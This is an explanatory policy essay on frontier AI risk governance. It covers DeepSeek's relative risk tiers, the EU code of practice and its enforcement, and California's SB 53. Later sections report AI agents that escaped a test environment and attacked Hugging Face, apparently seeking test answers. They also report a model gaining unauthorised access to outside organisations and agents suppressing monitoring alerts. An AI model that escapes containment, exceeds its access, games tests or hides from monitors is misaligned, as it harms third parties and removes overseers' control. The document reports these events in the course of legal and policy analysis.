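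In this invented example, DeepSeek has a new model that is better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model but worse at biology. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. The scores simplify DeepSeek's process, which relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
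| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek cannot release the biology skills and hold back the hacking skills, because both are in the same weights. The L2 rating for cyberattacks therefore applies to the whole download, and the ethics committee has to approve its release. If the model had scored 80 or more for cyberattacks, the committee would also have needed a documented safety margin. The hosted version is assessed separately with the filters running, and a public chatbot in mainland China must also be filed with the regulator.

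### How a rival's release changes the tier

Suppose another company releases an open-weight model that scores 65 for cyberattacks while DeepSeek's committee is still deliberating. DeepSeek's model has not changed, but it is now L1 in every area. DeepSeek can release it under its standard procedure, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Under a fixed threshold of 60, the model would still need both.

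One reasonable argument for letting the tier move is that an attacker who can already download a better hacking model gains little from a slightly worse one. Withholding the worse model would then deprive DeepSeek's users of it and protect almost nobody. But the weaker model could be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, in which case releasing it would help attackers who could not use the stronger one.

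The bigger problem arises if the strongest open-weight model is too dangerous. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for cyberattacks corresponds to a score of 70, and a careless developer releases an open-weight model that scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 72 would then be L1, even though it is over the line. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk would still apply, but the model's tier would no longer trigger the analysis most likely to reveal that risk. One careless company could therefore reduce scrutiny for every company behind it that used the same system.

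OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its requirements in response to a rival's release, but it promises to announce the change and to check first that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. By contrast, DeepSeek's tiers move automatically. DeepSeek could fix much of this problem by doing a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, including models in L1.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. If closed models improve, a model that would have been L3 last year becomes L2. But ChinaTechNews describes the comparison group as closed models available through an API, so DeepSeek's next model will reach L3 sooner if American companies keep their best models from the public. Anthropic's pause on general releases could therefore make DeepSeek's rule stricter.

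The practical advantage of relative tiers is that DeepSeek can assign them by running the same tests on several models, without knowing the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic has struggled for three years to define such thresholds. DeepSeek still faces that difficulty at L2 and L3, where it must say how close a model comes to a red line. The company uses the comparison with rivals to decide how closely to examine a model, and at L3 it uses the red line to decide whether it may release the weights.

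### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This protects test results from pressure to release the model, but it protects the final decision less, because people who build and sell the model can sit on the committee that approves it.

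The committee also has wide discretion. DeepSeek has not published a minimum size for the safety margin, and it does not commit to publishing its full analyses of L3 models. It could release a very dangerous model with a tiny margin and still comply with its policy, as long as it documented the margin internally. Outsiders would know that the committee was satisfied, but not how close the decision was.

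DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, and this promise is easier to check. In each card, the company is to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and explain why it released the model. If DeepSeek does this, it will disclose far more than Chinese developers usually did in SemiAnalysis's count.

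Open weights also let critics check DeepSeek's work in ways they can't with closed models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the tests without filters. But they can do this only after release, when DeepSeek can no longer withdraw the weights. The company plans to monitor public reports and research after release and to accept reports of problems, which may help it warn people or improve the next model. A staged release, in which selected testers received the weights first, would be more useful because their findings could still stop the wider release. DeepSeek promises only to consider a staged release at L2.

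The tiers apply to models that DeepSeek is considering for release. A model used only for the company's own research would not need a tier, although DeepSeek promises to protect its models from theft. China's filing procedure has a similar gap, so neither it nor the tiers would stop DeepSeek from using a dangerous model internally.

### Whose standards DeepSeek used

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek took its categories of red lines partly from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which is published jointly by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, neither of which is a regulator. The red lines in the framework's first version apply regardless of what other developers have released, so the framework supplies the fixed standard that DeepSeek's tiers lack. Concordia AI helped write the framework and then carried out the evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned in November, a dual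 role much like METR's with Anthropic.

Press reports on the policy do not mention any Chinese state standard among its sources. European law may have had more influence. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. DeepSeek uses the same term, and IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy covers risks from the "high-impact dual-use capabilities" of the models it develops. DeepSeek's four risk areas also closely match those in the EU's code of practice, except that the code includes radiological and nuclear risks. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but it does not prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply with European law.

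The policy supplements the Chinese regulator's rules. Filing mainly tests what a public chatbot says, while DeepSeek's committee considers what a stranger could do with the weights. The state has set no standard for judging the risk from released weights, so DeepSeek had to use its own. Officials can still replace DeepSeek's published tiers with a binding threshold.

DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for managing the risks of its own models, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy is therefore a voluntary commitment, and DeepSeek does not claim to set rules for its competitors either. DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use cover the four kinds of harm, so users face some conditions. However, it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright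 notice. The terms can therefore restrict users of the hosted service much more than people who download a model.

The people most at risk from a bad decision are those an attacker might harm with a downloaded model, and they have no say in the committee's vote. DeepSeek had this power over them before it wrote the policy, but publishing its tiers gave them and their governments a rule to criticise.

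### Reactions and earlier Chinese policies

Early Chinese commentators were interested but cautious. Cheng contrasts DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had recently slowed some of their work, and presents DeepSeek's tiers as an attempt to control risk while staying open. But Cheng calls the text only a starting point and says the real tests are whether DeepSeek can keep up the evaluations without filters, how it will measure the safety margin, and whether it can respond in time to warning signs after a release. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce commitments they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

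ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek's best models may be available only as a hosted service, so foreign users would have to send their data to its servers or use a weaker model. It adds that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to run their own safety tests before using downloaded weights in high-risk applications.

ChinaTechNews also reports that the policy has been described as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open weights. That claim is narrow. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a company, had published thresholds earlier. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published their promised frameworks by December 2025. DeepSeek was therefore probably the first leading Chinese company to publish a policy this detailed, though a rival may have published one that drew less notice during 2026.

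DeepSeek had reportedly kept the results of earlier frontier-risk tests private. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, wrote that Beijing's caution drives companies to keep such information about AI risks confidential. By December 2026 the government's standards committee had written openly about models that resist shutdown, which probably made it safer for a company to discuss that danger in public.

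## The European Union's code of practice

DeepSeek set its own red lines, and its own committee decides how close a model may come to them. A company that offers a comparable model in the European Union also proposes its own limits, but it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission can reject those limits.

### Law, code and company framework

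The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the large-scale danger that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) requires a developer to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article sets no capability thresholds or pass marks, so the AI Office arranges, under Article 56, for a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it can write common rules itself.

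Each company that signs the code writes its own safety framework. For biological weapons, for example, the Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risk, and the code requires it to define measurable levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards for each. The company chooses the levels and might set one at the point where a model could help a science graduate make a weapon.

### How experts and companies drafted the code

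In the autumn of 2024, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, among them AI developers, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

Developers had a stronger role in drafting the code than civil society groups and academics did. Article 56 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised as privileged access.

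Large developers wanted a shorter code that stayed closer to the Act. In February 2025 Google objected to the draft requirements on copyright and outside testing, and Meta said it would not sign the draft as it stood.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The drafters merged some commitments, so the lower number is only weak evidence that they relaxed the rules. They also left out key performance indicators, which would have given officials common measures of each company's progress. Article 56 calls for such indicators only "as appropriate".

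The code's second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third made this optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the drafters were making part of the law voluntary. Under the final text, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also consider other risks, including discrimination and threats to democracy, but they decide whether their model poses them.

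### What the safety chapter requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) built on the frameworks that companies had already published and made several of their optional features standard. In its framework, a company must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, who is responsible for each part of the work, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of danger than any it has now. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is adequate and record any failures to follow it.

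The company itself judges whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

This rule has no exception for a company whose rivals are reckless. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and in February 2026 it withdrew its own promise to stop, so the code may now restrict it more than its own policy does. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and could try to account for its rivals' conduct in them. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that justification was good enough.

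Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that it has a model with systemic risk, and plans to release the model on 5 April. The code requires the developer to approve its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The release date sets the earlier deadline here, so the developer must approve the framework by 22 March. The AI Office must then receive it within five business days.

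The developer must also write a model report that justifies releasing the model and includes all relevant test results. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. But the report isn't due until the day of release, and the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until the public is already using the model. In China, by contrast, a chatbot cannot open to the public until its filing is complete.

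| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the code requires the company to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full report, redacted only where national security law requires | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
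| Detailed design and test records | Whatever it requests | Nothing |

A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The publication rule is much weaker than the reporting rule. A company can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would help an attacker from its published summaries. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company considers a risk acceptable but not see enough evidence to dispute that judgment.

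The code partly makes up for this by giving independent evaluators free access to models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Employees get less protection. The code says one sign of a healthy culture is that a company does not punish staff who take concerns to the authorities. That would not clearly cover people like the OpenAI researchers whose dispute with the company was about communication with METR, a private evaluator.

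The AI Office is still working out what some of these requirements mean. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on who inside a company should manage systemic risk, with a detailed checklist. The code says a company can meet this requirement by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. Stelling and colleagues had found that the companies' frameworks were often weak on such governance.

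### Who signed, and what the others must do

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are too small to have a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

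Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission suggests in its guidelines that the company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the differences. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025) that such companies may face closer scrutiny. DeepSeek's new policy could be part of its evidence of compliance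 if the company has a model that the Act covers. But the policy is mainly about decisions to release models, and the Commission would also want to know how DeepSeek reports incidents and protects its models.

The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law, so the Commission could still find that a signatory's limits are too lax.

### Enforcement since August 2026

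The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. It might gain more than that by releasing a profitable model early, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

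The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public and reports from whistleblowers.

Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Yicai reported.

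In September a Commission spokesman told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient and had demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked again, and its questions included how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these accounts mentions a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

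In this episode, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said a good deal in public about their safety practices, but the regulator still asked for more. Publishing had given officials documents to assess, and they found them inadequate.

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model falls outside the law even when it attacks somebody. Signatories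 to the code promise to manage risks throughout development, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or obstructing its enforcement.

### Delays to the formal European standards

The EU normally fills in the details of product laws through harmonised standards. The Commission requests them from European standards organisations, where experts from companies and other bodies negotiate the text. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, which is stronger protection than the code provides.

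For AI, this process is running late. The first standards, meant for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, were not ready in time for the law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the rules for these systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028.

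The regulation did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Although the experts finished the code about ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, developers of those models had it to work from, so leaving the detail to a process faster than legislation worked in their case. For high-risk systems, the EU relied on private bodies for the detail and had to postpone its own law when their work was late.

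The same regulation removed the Commission's power, under the original Article 56, to formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

### Whether the state sets the standard

The EU has taken over some of the four tasks of standard-setting more fully than others. The Commission punishes violations, but it shares the work of checking with the companies and outside evaluators. Companies still choose most of the tests and propose how much risk is acceptable, although the Commission can reject what they propose.

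The value of that veto depends on the Commission's ability to use it. The Act sets no number for acceptable risk, so officials who reject a company's limit must explain why it is too high without a published figure to cite. They also need to know whether the company's evidence is sound. In November 2026 The Future Society, two other non-profits and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and the amount of computing power a company uses. Until it does, the Commission will find it easier to reject a badly argued report than a well-argued one based on poor tests.

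Companies also influence the standard through the code's definitions. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. With that measure alone, companies could keep the standard low by all improving their methods slowly. But in many places the code requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A regulator can therefore demand a better method that no leading company has adopted, provided that researchers have shown it works.

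Public authorities still have a much stronger role here than under the American frameworks, where nobody outside Anthropic could reject its choice of threshold. Elected representatives and national governments passed the Act, which gives the Commission its authority over these companies. Rost rated the Act's accountability as "strained" in April 2026, four months before the Commission could enforce these duties. The new powers justify a better rating in principle, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will overrule a company.

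Meta is partly right that the code goes further than the law. The code includes forecasts of future capabilities, updated reports every six months and free access for outside evaluators, none of which Article 55 mentions. A company can reject these measures and comply in another way, so the code does not add legal duties. This freedom is limited, however, because the Commission encourages companies that don't sign to measure themselves against the code. If Meta can show that it controls the same risks by other means, the Commission should accept that. But a duty as broad as "assess and mitigate" needs interpretation, and Meta has not shown that the Commission should leave that to each developer.

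Critics from civil society are right that companies had better access to the drafters, and the drafts moved towards what companies wanted on discrimination and performance indicators. The evidence that companies weakened the rules on catastrophic risk is less convincing. The final code kept outside testing, which Google had opposed, although a company can skip it if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if its model is no riskier than one already assessed. The code also kept the rule against going ahead with an unacceptable risk, but the drafters had let each company propose what "unacceptable" means from the start, which was the more serious concession.

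## California's disclosure law

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets each large developer decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to publish its rules and follow them. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own rules. Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot tell a company that the risk it plans to accept is too high.

### Who must publish, and what

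The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), also counts later rounds of training, so further training can bring an existing model under the law.

Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A start-up could train an enormous model with investors' money and would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed that threshold. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

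The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. Harms such as discrimination, or a chatbot harming one teenager, are left to other laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

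A large developer's framework must describe how it handles ten subjects. Companies were already writing about most of them, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and the protection of model weights. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. But the statute only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. For example, a company must explain how it defines its capability thresholds, but it can set them at any level.

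| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it | The public |
| Report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
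| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Companies may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

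SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The listed recipients do not include private evaluators such as METR, so these provisions would give little help to researchers in the position of the three OpenAI dismissed, at least for what they told METR.

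A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to file a required report or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. At $1 million each, California would have to prove 300 violations to match the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

### Why California dropped its stricter bill

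In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the later law, SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Developers would still have written their own safety plans, but because of the duty of care, a court could have decided that a plan was not good enough. Under SB 53, a weak plan is legal as long as the company publishes it, follows it, and does not lie about it.

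Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting, among other things, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. This objection only partly explains the change from SB 1047 to SB 53, because SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them. But an arbitrary threshold does less harm when companies above it have to publish documents than when they have to redesign their products.

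Newsom also asked a group of experts to study the problem, and their report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. SB 53 omits the kill switch and the compulsory audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes. Legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Making an existing practice mandatory was politically easier than inventing a new duty, and legislators did not have to choose safeguards for a technology whose developers keep revising their own thresholds.

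Legislators acknowledged the drawback of this choice in the statute. They wrote that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", which SB 53 does not itself require.

### The incentive to write vague rules

If the state punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company's lawyers have a reason to write rules that are hard to break. In this invented example, a new model completes 52% of the tasks in the developer's cyberattack test. The company gives an outside evaluator six working days with the model before releasing it. The table compares two clauses the company might have published beforehand.

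| | Precise clause | Vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| **The promise** | If a model completes more than 40% of our cyberattack test, an outside evaluator will test its safeguards for at least 20 working days before release. | If a model may pose severe cyber risks, we will consider appropriate outside testing before release. |
| **What the Attorney General must prove** | The score, the dates of the outside testing and the date of release | That the risk might have been severe, and that the company did not consider testing or chose an inappropriate amount |
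| **The company's best defence** | That it changed the clause first | That it discussed the matter and judged six days appropriate |

The company that writes the precise clause makes the more useful promise but is more likely to pay a penalty. The state could win a case under that clause with three documents, and good faith would not excuse the company, because the statute's good-faith exception covers false statements, not failures to follow the framework. Under the vague clause, the company might defeat the case with the minutes of one meeting. A judge could still find that six days were plainly inadequate, but the Attorney General would need expert witnesses to argue it and might choose an easier case.

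A company could avoid even the precise clause. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could drop the 20-day rule just before a release and tell the public afterwards. A court might hold that the old text applied until the new one was published, but the statute does not specify this. Openly withdrawing a promise is even simpler. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic abandoned its commitment to stop, and the law required only a published justification for such a change.

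A $1 million fine gives a large developer little reason to keep an expensive promise, but also little reason to avoid making one. A larger fine would make companies more careful to obey their precise commitments, but it would also encourage them to make fewer. A legislature that wants larger fines therefore needs to specify more of what a framework must contain.

A dispute over wording arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

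OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this autonomy, but also said it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement. OpenAI therefore wrote the clause, explained what it meant when releasing the model, and decided whether the model met the condition.

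Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, so it has a stake in showing that the law has force. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it brought a case, a court would have to decide what the clause meant, and OpenAI's later explanation would not necessarily settle that.

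Supporters of disclosure point to three legal requirements in reply to the problem of vagueness. First, the statute sets minimum contents for the framework, so a company that left out thresholds altogether would break the law, although it could still describe its approach to them in general terms. Second, the company must report on each new model, summarising the results of its risk assessments and saying how far outsiders were involved. This helps more, because it applies even if the framework is vague. Third, the company may not mislead readers about either the results or the outsiders' involvement.

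A stronger reply is that disclosure lets outsiders compare companies. The SaferAI researchers could identify vague frameworks because other companies had written more specific ones, while the Seoul signatories that published nothing escaped this criticism. Large developers covered by SB 53 no longer have the option of publishing nothing. Customers, insurers and regulators elsewhere can compare their frameworks with those of competitors, although this only helps if they care enough to do so.

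Legislators can also tighten the rules later, using what they learn from the first frameworks. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on updating which models and developers the law covers. But the legislature has not assigned any agency to recommend more precise requirements for what the frameworks contain, so it would have to develop those itself.

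### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, escaped from a test environment onto the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes some safeguards while it trains and tests models, and that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. None of these allegations has been tested at trial. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

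The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company had said that it tested such models in secure conditions and monitored them closely, but the state alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the complaint says the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

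OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

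The title page of the complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. SB 53 could still matter, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. The accusation about internal policies could also include OpenAI's published framework, but that passage does not name the policies.

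SB 53 fits the incident awkwardly. A critical safety incident under the statute normally involves death, injury or the harm of an actual catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these at Hugging Face. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies, though California could answer that the company was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty. So even if hundreds of agents attacked another company for days, it would be debatable whether their developer had to report it within 15 days, or at all.

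The older laws also offer stronger remedies than their fines suggest. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misled customers. But Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Either order could cost far more than the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53.

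### How published statements become evidence

Much of the state's case rests on OpenAI's own statements. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

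Four advocacy groups had gone further on 12 November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a court to stop the companies, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as halting further development. The complaint quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

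A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that executives should say less. The effect on the public would depend on what they stop saying. If a company falsely claims that it constantly monitors its test models, people who rely on the claim are worse off than if they had never heard it. The prospect of a lawsuit makes such assurances more credible because it gives companies a reason not to make false ones.

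The lawsuits could discourage companies from warning that their products might be catastrophic. The public needs such warnings, but a plaintiff can use them to prove that a company knew the danger. Staying quiet gives a company only limited protection, however. Investigators can demand internal documents, and a company that discussed a danger internally while hiding it from the public would look worse than one that had warned people. Some warnings are also compulsory, such as those that American securities law requires in a prospectus. There is little sign so far that the suits have stopped executives from speaking. Amodei published a long essay on the need to slow AI development 18 days after the advocacy groups sued, though that is one case and only a few weeks have passed.

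The deterrent could do the most damage by discouraging companies from disclosing incidents. A developer that reveals a loss of control gives plaintiffs evidence that they would not get from a rival that says nothing. If the state's figures are right, OpenAI publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents it later admitted to investigators. The figures do not show why it left out the others, which it may have thought too minor to publish, but they suggest that the public should not rely on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily.

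SB 53 partly protects companies that report incidents honestly. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so a company can tell the state what went wrong without making it public. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year. Because every developer of a frontier model has the same duty to report, an honest company is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals. Extending the law's definition of an incident to include serious losses of control that injure nobody would clearly cover cases like the one at Hugging Face.

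### New York's law and the dispute with Washington

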